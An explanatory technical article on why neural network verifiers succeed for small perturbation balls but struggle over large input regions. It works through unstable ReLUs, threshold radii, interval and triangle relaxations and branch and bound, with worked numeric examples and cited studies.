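# Why neural network verification works for small perturbation balls but fails for large input regions

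## What does a verifier prove, and over which inputs?

A neural network verifier is a program that searches for a proof of a statement about what a trained network computes. A typical statement has the form "for every input in this set, the output is acceptable". The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier has to cover them all at once instead of running the network on each one. Researchers have applied verifiers to image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and robot controllers.

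Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can prove a network recognises cats because nobody can define a picture of a cat mathematically, which is why people train networks for the task. People can specify narrower properties. For example, a slight change in brightness should not change a network's classification from dog to zebra, and a collision avoidance system should not report a clear path when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each property consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the difficulty of proving it depends heavily on the size of the set.

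### The network and the query

A network with n inputs and m outputs is a function f that turns n real numbers into m real numbers. In a feed-forward network the numbers pass through a series of layers and never loop back. Each hidden layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant to each sum, and then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. In symbols, with h⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input:

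z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, and h⁽ⁱ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ⁱ⁾)

Training sets the weights W and the constants b, which stay fixed during verification. The numbers z that enter the ReLUs are called pre-activations. The last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs are scores, and an image classifier assigns the class with the highest score. Since max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces, the whole function f is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph is made of flat facets that meet at creases.

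A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a property. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes the region and the property as a pair of conditions (Φ, Ψ) and asks whether Ψ holds of the output f(x) for every x that satisfies Φ. Many tools reduce this to the sign of a single number. To show that a picture keeps the label "dog" against the rival "zebra", a tool subtracts the zebra score from the dog score and checks whether the difference stays positive. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the subtraction as part of the network's last layer, so f(x) becomes the difference itself. The query is then whether f(x) > 0 for every x in the region C, or equivalently whether the minimum of f over C, written f*, is positive. A classifier with 100 classes has 99 such differences to check for each picture.

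A query can end in three ways: the verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the region whose output breaks the property), or leaves the question undecided. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0, respectively. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof can't be checked that way, so trust in it depends heavily on the program that produced it. The scoring of the field's annual contest reflects this need for trust. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct answer of either kind earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and an undecided query, including one that hit its time limit, scored zero.

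### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "undecided" to every query would be sound. Completeness is harder, because a complete verifier must settle every query correctly if it has enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this as never returning "unknown" and never reporting a violation that is not real.

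Incomplete verifiers give up completeness for speed. They use a relaxation, a simpler set that contains everything the network can compute, to derive a lower bound on f*. If the true minimum is 0.4, a lower bound of 0.1 proves the property, but a lower bound of −0.2 leaves it undecided because the minimum could still be on either side of zero. Treating every such case as a violation would produce the false alarms that *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) attributes to approximate methods. Many complete verifiers start from the same loose bounds and then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each part again until every part is settled.

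The words "enough time" in that definition matter because a complete verifier with a two-minute limit can return "undecided", just as an incomplete one can. When a sound verifier fails on a large region, its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time or memory, but it has not certified anything false.

Most of the mathematics of verification concerns a network that calculates with real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. Some tools account for rounding. When a tool does not, its proof applies only to the real-number network, and the deployed program may behave differently in borderline cases. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore distinguishes the theoretical network from the deployed one. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) identify the mismatch as a source of unsound results. Their new version of this standard language for writing queries requires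 the writer to declare the type of number involved. Rounding can also affect counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues tested each one in a fixed software environment, but they concede that the verdict can change with the details of the arithmetic when an input is extremely close to the boundary of a property.

### From testing points to bounding sets

Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and inspects the results. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard example in verification. Its designers explored neural networks as a replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and argue that such simulations cannot rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous function. An error can lie between two test points, however many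 points are tested.

Digital images are finite in number, but there are too many to test one by one, even within a small perturbation ball. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each usually on a scale of 256 brightness levels. If each number can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures to test, a count with 1,466 digits.

A verifier avoids checking inputs one by one by running the network on a whole set at once. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small network. One of its neurons has the pre-activation 0.4x₀ − 0.5x₁ − 0.8, where x₀ ranges over [−2, 2] and x₁ over [−1, 1]. A weighted sum over a box always reaches its extremes at corners, so two evaluations are enough to bound the pre-activation for the infinitely many inputs in this region. The minimum,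 at x₀ = −2 and x₁ = 1, is −0.8 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −2.1. The maximum, at x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −1, is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.5. These two values are the neuron's pre-activation bounds, usually written l and u. The ReLU turns the interval [−2.1, 0.5] into [0, 0.5], which the verifier passes to the next layer.

These bounds are exact in the first layer. In deeper layers they remain sound but are generally wider than the true ranges, because the neurons in a layer all depend on the same inputs and cannot reach their extremes independently.

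### Stable and unstable ReLUs

A ReLU returns its pre-activation when that value is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is linear over any region where the sign stays the same. For example, a neuron might have pre-activation z = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. If each input varies by at most 0.1 around the point (0.8, 0.3), z lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Since z is always positive there, the verifier can replace the ReLU exactly with x₁ − x₂. If both inputs range over all of [0, 1], z ranges over [−1, 1]. The ReLU returns 0.5 at (0.8, 0.3) and 0 at (0.3, 0.8), and no single linear expression describes it over the whole square.

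A ReLU is stable over a region if its pre-activation keeps one sign there. The verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the pre-activation. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero, so in both cases it is linear over the region. The ReLU is unstable if l < 0 < u, since the verifier's bounds then don't rule out either sign.

Whether a ReLU is stable depends on both the network and the region, but the number of ReLUs a verifier counts as unstable also depends on how tight its bounds are. Duong and colleagues first compute the interval [−0.16, 0.9] for another neuron, in the second layer of their small network, so its ReLU counts as unstable. A more careful calculation over the same region, using linear programming, raises the lower end to 0.0, and the ReLU then counts as stable.

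### Four kinds of region

Much of the literature concerns a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε, the radius, of a given input x₀. The usual distance measure is the ℓ∞ norm, under which each coordinate can change independently by up to ε, so the "ball" is a box with equal sides. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, with ε = 1/255. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture can therefore change by up to one brightness step, which makes the effective input dimension, the number of coordinates that vary within the region, 3,072.

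For a ball around an input x₀, the property to prove is local robustness. Katz and colleagues define a network as locally robust at x₀ if every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε receives the same label as x₀ (ε is used here for the radius). A proof for one photograph of a dog implies nothing about the next photograph, and if the network mislabels x₀, the proof shows only that it gives the neighbours the same wrong label.

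In a control system the inputs are physical quantities, and an engineer can describe a situation as a box of states. Each ACAS Xu network receives the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. One property from Katz and colleagues covers an intruder nearly straight ahead and approaching. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the bearing is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, the intruder's heading is within about 0.04 radians of directly opposite, and both aircraft fly at more than 950 feet per second. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score anywhere in this box. The chosen advisory may otherwise vary within the box, and the property is not defined around a central input.

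Other properties apply to the whole admissible input space. Another ACAS Xu property requires that a network for encounters with a large vertical separation never advise a strong turn. Its region includes every distance up to 60,760 feet, every pair of angles, and the full range of both speeds. Ladner and colleagues describe a more recent example, the cersyve benchmark, whose networks serve as safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. A certificate marks a set of states as safe. The verifier must show, over the entire bounded state space, that no state in the safe set breaks the task's constraints and that the controlled system never leaves the set once inside it. A proof around sample states is not enough, because the certificate must hold at every state. The whole pixel space is a less natural choice for image classifiers because, as Albarghouthi points out,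 most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and it doesn't matter how a network labels them.

People often care about the set of images a camera could take of one object. The MetaRoom benchmark in the same competition starts from a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes and generates the pictures a camera would record as it shifts along one axis or turns about another. The movements are tiny, for example a hundred-thousandth of a metre. Each picture has 5,376 numbers, and many of them change together, but the pictures form a curve in pixel space because only the camera's position or angle varies. To make the query fit standard tools, the benchmark records the lowest and highest value each pixel reaches during the movement and uses the resulting box. This box contains every picture on the curve and many that no camera position would produce, and a verifier has to prove the label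 for those as well.

Global robustness requires that any two sufficiently close inputs, anywhere in the domain, receive matching outputs. A semantic property, as in the camera example, is stated over meaningful changes such as rotation, lighting or paraphrase, instead of raw coordinates.

How hard a network is to verify depends on both its size and the size of the input region. The networks in the 2026 competition range from about a hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. Verifiers can handle classifiers with millions of parameters when the region is a tiny ball, but can fail on far smaller networks when the region is large. Enlarging the region changes how many of the network's ReLUs a verifier can treat as linear, even though the network itself stays the same.

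## Why do more ReLUs become unstable as the region grows?

For a ReLU in the first hidden layer, a short formula gives the exact radius at which it becomes unstable. Its pre-activation is z = w·x + b, where w is the neuron's list of weights and w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Every input in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ has the form x₀ + δ, where each coordinate of δ lies between −ε and ε, so

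z = (w·x₀ + b) + w·δ

The bracketed part is the pre-activation at the centre of the ball and stays fixed. The part w·δ is largest when each coordinate δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight wᵢ. Each product is then ε|wᵢ|, and the products add up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. Reversing every sign gives the minimum, −ε‖w‖₁. Over the whole ball, z therefore ranges over

(w·x₀ + b) ± ε‖w‖₁

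This interval extends to both sides of zero exactly when ε‖w‖₁ > |w·x₀ + b|. The ReLU is stable up to the threshold radius

ε* = |w·x₀ + b| / ‖w‖₁

and unstable at every larger radius. In geometric terms, ε* is the ℓ∞ distance from x₀ to the flat surface w·x + b = 0, where the ReLU switches between off and on.

The formula also shows why the effective input dimension matters. Suppose a neuron has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, so that ‖w‖₁ = 30.72. The pre-activation can move by 0.12 if every pixel value can change by 1/255, but by only 0.00004 if just one pixel value can.

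### An example with four neurons

The table shows four first-layer ReLUs with two inputs as a ball around x₀ = (0, 0) grows. Each interval is the exact range of a ReLU's pre-activation over that ball.

| Pre-activation | Threshold radius | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 0.2 | 0.2/2 = 0.1 | [0.1, 0.3] | [−0.2, 0.6] | [−0.6, 1.0] | [−1.0, 1.4] | [−1.8, 2.2] |
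| x₁ − x₂ + 0.6 | 0.6/2 = 0.3 | [0.5, 0.7] | [0.2, 1.0] | [−0.2, 1.4] | [−0.6, 1.8] | [−1.4, 2.6] |
| 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 | [−1.65, −1.35] | [−2.1, −0.9] | [−2.7, −0.3] | [−3.3, 0.3] | [−4.5, 1.5] |
| x₁ − 3x₂ + 3.2 | 3.2/4 = 0.8 | [3.0, 3.4] | [2.4, 4.0] | [1.6, 4.8] | [0.8, 5.6] | [−0.8, 7.2] |
| **Unstable ReLUs** | | **0** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

The number of unstable ReLUs is a step function of ε that jumps at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. It never falls, because a larger ball contains every input in a smaller one, so a ReLU that switches between on and off within the smaller ball also does so within the larger one.

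The thresholds depend on the centre of the ball as well as on the network. The third pre-activation is zero at (0.5, 0.5), so its ReLU is unstable in every ball centred there, however small. The other three ReLUs have thresholds of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.55. The same network with the same ε can therefore be easier to verify around one photograph than around another.

### Deeper layers

A ReLU in a deeper layer also has a threshold radius, but a verifier usually can't get it directly from the weights. It computes bounds layer by layer, and these bounds widen partly because the true range of values grows and partly because the calculation overestimates that range.

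Both effects appear in a small extension of the example. At ε = 0.05 the first two ReLUs in the table are always on, so their outputs are h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.2, in [0.1, 0.3], and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.6, in [0.5, 0.7]. Suppose a second-layer neuron has pre-activation z = h₂ − h₁ − 0.25. In interval arithmetic, the lower bound on z uses the lowest h₂ and the highest h₁, which gives 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.25 = −0.05. The upper bound uses the highest h₂ and the lowest h₁, which gives 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.35. The interval [−0.05, 0.35] contains both negative and positive values, so the verifier counts the ReLU as unstable.

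Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ cancels the x₁ terms and leaves z = 0.15 − 2x₂. This ranges over [0.05, 0.25], so z is always positive and the ReLU is stable, contrary to the interval result. The interval calculation combines the lowest h₂, which occurs at x₁ = −0.05, with the highest h₁, which occurs at x₁ = 0.05, but no single input has both values. The ReLU's true threshold radius is 0.075, but interval arithmetic gives 0.0375, half the true value.

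In this example, the interval widths double at each layer, from 0.1 for each input to 0.2 for each first-layer neuron and 0.4 for the second-layer neuron. At every layer, interval arithmetic multiplies the widths by the absolute values of the incoming weights and adds the results. A ReLU can narrow an interval by cutting off its negative part, but it never widens one. Some of this growth also occurs in the true range. If the two second-layer weights were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, both the computed interval and the true range of z would be three times as wide.

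Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, warn that such bounds may grow exponentially with depth. For example, if the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 5, five layers can multiply an interval's width by 5⁵ = 3,125. In a ball with ε = 1/255, each pixel's interval is 2/255 wide, so an interval in the fifth layer could be about 24.5 wide. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, points out that the looseness also accumulates, because each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide.

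A verifier can tighten the bounds by solving two optimisation problems for each neuron, to find the lowest and highest pre-activations consistent with the earlier layers. This accounts for the inputs that neurons share, but Tsay notes that it often scales poorly with network size. Tighter bounds also don't stabilise every ReLU. In the small network of Duong and colleagues, linear programming also narrowed the interval of another second-layer neuron from [−0.42, 0.16] to [−0.3, 0.09], but its ReLU stayed unstable.

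### How many linear pieces a ball meets

Each ReLU that switches inside the ball divides it into a part where the ReLU is off and a part where it is on. Together, these divisions cut the ball into pieces on which the network is linear. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) shows that if C neurons may switch within the ball, it contains at most 2^C pieces. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the same exponential count to describe the worst case for an exact verifier.

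The actual number of pieces can be much lower than the ceiling of 2^C. At the five radii in the table, the square around (0, 0) contains 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 pieces with positive area, while the ceiling is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Two lines that cross the square divide it into only three pieces unless they also cross each other inside it. The four lines divide the entire plane into 11 pieces.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard even for one hidden layer, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. They also identify six definitions of a linear region that give different counts. Much of the theory concerns averages or the distance to the nearest boundary between pieces, rather than exact counts.

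*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a formula for this distance. For each neuron, the formula divides the size of the pre-activation at the input by the length of its gradient, which lists the pre-activation's slope along each input coordinate. The smallest of these ratios is the distance to the nearest boundary. The formula resembles the one for the threshold radius, but uses Euclidean distance instead of ℓ∞ distance and local slopes instead of first-layer weights.

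They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary between linear pieces. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between roughly 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For a network with 64 neurons, that is between 0.006 and 0.023. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the pattern extends to larger networks, a typical input to a network with more than about 400 neurons lies closer than 1/255 to a boundary. Even the smallest balls in common use would then contain more than one linear piece. Verification can still succeed on these balls because only a few ReLUs switch.

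The number of pieces grows with the region at a rate that depends on the number of inputs. For networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to its length times the number of neurons, so doubling the length doubles the count. In a second paper that year, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounded the average number of activation regions, sets of inputs that share one activation pattern, in a cube with side δ. With n inputs and at least n neurons, the bound is

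δⁿ (TN)ⁿ / n!

Here T is a constant that depends on the distribution of the weights and biases, and the result applies only to cubes above a minimum size. Doubling the cube's side multiplies the bound by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST digit. Because this is an upper bound, the real count may grow more slowly.

In their experiments, they counted the activation regions on infinite planes, each passing through the origin and two training images. A network with N neurons had roughly N²/2 regions on such a plane, and this number changed little during training. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800 regions, far fewer than the 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) conceivable on-off patterns of 60 ReLUs.

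Training also affects where the boundaries lie. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) derives the average density of boundaries in a vanishingly small ball around a data point, after adding a little random noise to the biases. A neuron contributes most to this density when its pre-activation is close to zero and has a steep slope, the same two conditions that make a threshold radius small. In earlier experiments, which the paper repeats in similar form, the number of linear pieces near the training data dropped late in training. A ball of fixed radius ε around the same image can therefore contain different numbers of boundaries at different stages of training.

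### Unstable ReLUs in trained networks

Researchers usually report the share of ReLUs that are unstable at the radius they want to certify. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports that 8.44% are unstable at ε = 2/255 in one version of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 17 million parameters. That network had already been modified to reduce the share, so we can infer little about ordinary classifiers from this figure.

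Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, measured the same MNIST networks at two radii, 0.1 and 0.3. They ran each network on 50 random perturbations of an image and recorded which ReLUs switched. This gives a lower bound on the true share of unstable ReLUs, because the samples can miss an input that flips a ReLU. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss in each ball, or an approximation to it. For networks trained this way, the two bounds on the unstable share nearly agreed, so few of the ReLUs that interval arithmetic classified as unstable were actually stable.

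At a given radius, the share of ReLUs that were unstable depended heavily on the training method. Networks with standard training had far more unstable ReLUs than those with adversarial training, which uses perturbed inputs found by an attack. Certified training reduced the share further when the test radius matched the training radius. At ε = 0.1, the share in a network trained with interval bounds was about a third of that in one trained with a strong adversarial method. Training for a larger radius did not always reduce the share further.

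In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) looked for the conditions that raise the number of unstable ReLUs during certified training. They wanted to explain why certified training often produces less accurate networks than adversarial training. For each pass through the data, they calculated the average share of ReLUs whose bounds included zero, then added up these shares over the training run.

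They varied the perturbation budget (the radius ε), the margin (the smallest distance between two data points with different labels), and the alignment. Alignment measures how closely an allowed perturbation can point along the shortest path to the ideal decision boundary, so it describes the perturbation set, not the network's weights.

One set of experiments used 500 points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons had to identify each point's sphere, and the researchers could change the margin by moving the spheres closer together. They also varied the budget and alignment on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but they could not control the margin in real images. The number of unstable ReLUs rose with a larger budget, a smaller margin and stronger alignment.

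The alignment experiment enlarged the region without increasing ε. It let each input move by up to ε along any one of k random, mutually perpendicular directions, and increased k. For a first-layer neuron with weights w, the pre-activation can change by at most ε times the largest |w·s| among the allowed directions s. Adding a direction can raise this maximum but can't lower it, so for fixed weights the threshold radius either falls or stays the same.

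The accuracy gap grew with the budget too. Robust error is the share of test images for which an attack within the ball produced a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, with balls measured in Euclidean distance, a certified method based on a relatively tight relaxation had a robust error of 23.3% at a radius of 9/255, compared with 21.7% for adversarial training. At 72/255, the certified method's error was 63.0% and adversarial training's was 38.6%.

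De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained a new network for each budget, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of enlarging the ball while keeping the network fixed. They suggest that a larger budget or a smaller margin requires a more intricate decision boundary, with more linear pieces near the training points. Their counts of unstable ReLUs would then reflect both a wider ball and a different network. They acknowledge that they could not change the number of unstable ReLUs while holding everything else fixed, so the link between that number and the accuracy gap is a correlation.

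### The limit of the whole domain

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the entire input space of an image classifier is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 centred on a uniform mid-grey image. A ReLU that is stable over this ball is either off for every image or on for every image. An engineer can delete a neuron that is always off, because it outputs zero, and can sometimes merge one that is always on with other neurons, because its ReLU has no effect. A network that makes full use of its ReLUs therefore has nearly all of them unstable over the whole input space.

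Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, use ReLU stability to shrink networks without changing their outputs anywhere in the domain. They point out that instability is much easier to prove than stability. To show that a ReLU is unstable, it is enough to find one input that turns it on and another that turns it off, whereas a proof of stability has to cover every input. Their method first runs the training images through the network and rules out as stable any ReLU that is on for some images and off for others. Such a ReLU is unstable over every region that contains an image of each kind, however tight the verifier's bounds are.

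Tsay's counts come close to the limit where every ReLU is unstable. The networks approximate standard mathematical test functions over a fixed box of inputs, and Tsay uses interval arithmetic to compute bounds over the entire box. With two inputs and 25 neurons in each hidden layer, ordinary training on one of these functions left an average of 50.0 of 50 ReLUs unstable with two hidden layers, 75.0 of 75 with three, and 125.0 of 125 with five. The largest network, with five inputs and 250 ReLUs, averaged 249.9 unstable. Interval bounds are exact in the first layer, so the ReLUs counted as unstable there really are unstable, but some of those counted in deeper layers may be stable. Tsay obtained much lower counts by penalising wide bounds during training.

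Some trained networks do not fully use their ReLUs. Serra and colleagues removed about 20% of the neurons from MNIST classifiers without changing the output for any image in the domain. These classifiers were trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, at a strength that did not reduce accuracy.

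## How do unstable ReLUs raise the cost of a proof?

A stable ReLU adds little work to a proof, because a verifier can replace it exactly with a linear formula. A verifier can handle an unstable ReLU in two ways. It can examine the "on" and "off" cases separately, which is exact but can double the work, or it can replace the ReLU with a simpler shape that covers both cases, which is fast but imprecise. Most leading tools combine the two methods.

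### Fixing every ReLU on or off

Suppose U ReLUs are unstable over the input region. A verifier can get an exact answer by checking every activation pattern, which is a choice of on or off for each of these ReLUs. Setting a ReLU on replaces its output with its pre-activation z and adds the constraint z ≥ 0, while setting it off replaces the output with zero and adds z ≤ 0. Once every ReLU is set, the network's output f is a linear function of the input, and the constraints are linear inequalities.

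Finding the lowest value of f is then a linear program. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) similarly notes that verifying a network whose neurons only pass on their weighted sums reduces to a linear program, however many neurons it has.

Each unstable ReLU doubles the number of patterns, so with U unstable ReLUs the verifier has to solve at most 2^U linear programs. The lowest of their minima is the true minimum f*. Ten unstable ReLUs give at most 1,024 programs. Fifty give at most about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and solving them all would take more than 35 years at a million programs per second. Stable ReLUs make each program larger but don't increase the number.

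A mixed-integer program, in which some variables can take only whole-number values, can express all the cases at once. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe an encoding with a variable δ that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. For a ReLU with output y and pre-activation bounds l and u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

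Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. Only unstable ReLUs need such a variable. Enlarging the region makes more ReLUs unstable, so it adds binary variables to the problem even though the network stays the same. A general-purpose solver may have to try both values of each one.

### The triangle relaxation

If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the mixed-integer program becomes a single linear program, but y no longer has to equal the ReLU's true output and can lie anywhere in a triangle.

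On a graph of y against z, a ReLU with l < 0 < u is a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains this line is the triangle with those three points as corners. Its two lower sides are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and its upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives this line as the tightest linear upper bound on the ReLU.

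The vertical gap between the line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0. To the left of zero, the ReLU stays flat while the line falls towards it. To the right, the ReLU rises with slope 1 and catches up with the line, whose slope u/(u − l) is less than 1. At z = 0 the ReLU's output is zero, so the gap is the height of the line there:

largest gap = −ul/(u − l)

The triangle has a base of length |l| along the z-axis and a height of u, so its area is |l|u/2. For the symmetric interval [−a, a], the largest gap is a/2 and the area is a²/2, so doubling the interval's width doubles the gap and quadruples the area.

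For a first-layer neuron, both quantities follow from the threshold radius ε*, at which the ReLU becomes unstable. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε > ε*, the bounds l and u are the pre-activation at the centre minus and plus ε‖w‖₁. Substituting them into the formulas gives

largest gap = ½ ε‖w‖₁ (1 − (ε*/ε)²)

area = ½ ‖w‖₁² (ε² − ε*²)

Both are zero at the threshold radius and grow as the radius increases beyond it. The table shows them for one neuron from the earlier four-neuron example. Its pre-activation is x₁ + x₂ + 0.2, and its threshold radius is 0.1.

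| Radius ε | Pre-activation interval | Largest gap | Area of triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0, 0.4] | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.6] | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | [−0.6, 1.0] | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | [−1.0, 1.4] | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| 1 | [−1.8, 2.2] | 0.99 | 1.98 |

Linear programs are slow for large networks, so many tools use an even simpler shape. CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues build on, keeps the upper line but replaces the two lower sides with a single line y ≥ αz, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. For the interval [−a, a], this doubles the area to a², whatever the slope. But it lets CROWN work backwards from the output to the input, combining one linear bound per layer, without a linear programming solver. The calculation takes polynomial time and runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). A later version adjusts all the slopes to tighten the final bound.

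### One network on two regions

The effect of a larger region is easy to follow in a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Over the box of radius 0.1 around (0.75, 0.25), x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Both intervals are positive, so both ReLUs are always on and f = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Since x₁ ranges from 0.65 to 0.85, the output range is [1.3, 1.7]. This range is exact, and a single linear formula is enough to find it.

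Now let the region be the whole square [0, 1]². The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so the first ReLU is still stable. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so the second is unstable, and f = x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). So f equals 2x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere. Both expressions lie between 0 and 2 on the square, and f reaches 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), so its true range is [0, 2].

The crudest relaxation records only that the unstable ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], and ignores how it depends on the inputs. The upper bound is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The triangle relaxation keeps some of the dependence. Its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so

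f ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5

The right-hand side reaches 2.5 at (1, 1), where the true output is 2. The triangle is loosest at this corner because x₁ − x₂ = 0, and the error of 0.5 equals the gap a/2 for a = 1.

The triangle relaxation can therefore prove that f ≤ 2.5 on the square but not that f ≤ 2.2, although both are true. Splitting the unstable ReLU into its two cases removes the error. When the ReLU is on, f = 2x₁ ≤ 2, and when it is off, f = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Proving that f ≤ 2.2 this way takes two linear programs, one for each case.

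### How the gaps add up

In a network with one hidden layer, the output f is a weighted sum of ReLUs, so the relaxation's error is a weighted sum of its errors at each ReLU. When the triangle relaxation is used to find an upper bound on f, each unstable ReLU with a positive output weight adds at most that weight times the largest gap between the ReLU and its relaxation to the overestimate. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) proves a looser bound on the overestimate, which is also a sum but has one term per neuron.

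For example, 20 unstable ReLUs with pre-activations in [−0.1, 0.1] and output weights of 1 can add as much as 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the bound. If a larger region leaves 200 ReLUs unstable and widens their intervals to [−0.3, 0.3], they can add as much as 200 × 0.15 = 30. The actual error is usually smaller, because each ReLU's gap is largest when its pre-activation is zero, and a single input rarely makes all the pre-activations zero.

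In deeper networks, an error in one layer also widens the pre-activation bounds in the next. Suppose the two-ReLU network feeds a further neuron with pre-activation f − 2.2. Over the square, its true range is [−2.2, −0.2], so its ReLU is always off. With the triangle bound of 2.5 on f, the verifier computes [−2.2, 0.3] and treats this ReLU as unstable. It then has to relax this ReLU with another triangle, whose largest gap is 2.2 × 0.3/2.5 = 0.264, and it passes on outputs of up to 0.3 although the true output is always 0. Splitting the earlier ReLU lowers the bound on f to 2, so the later ReLU becomes stable and doesn't need to be split.

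### The limits of convex relaxations

Tightening the relaxation instead of splitting appears to help little if each ReLU is still treated separately. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports the best bounds such relaxations allow for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR images, a computation that took more than 22 CPU-years. An attack that finds misclassified images sets an upper limit on how many images any verifier can certify. Existing fast verifiers certified far fewer images than this limit, and the best possible bounds from these relaxations did not significantly narrow the gap.

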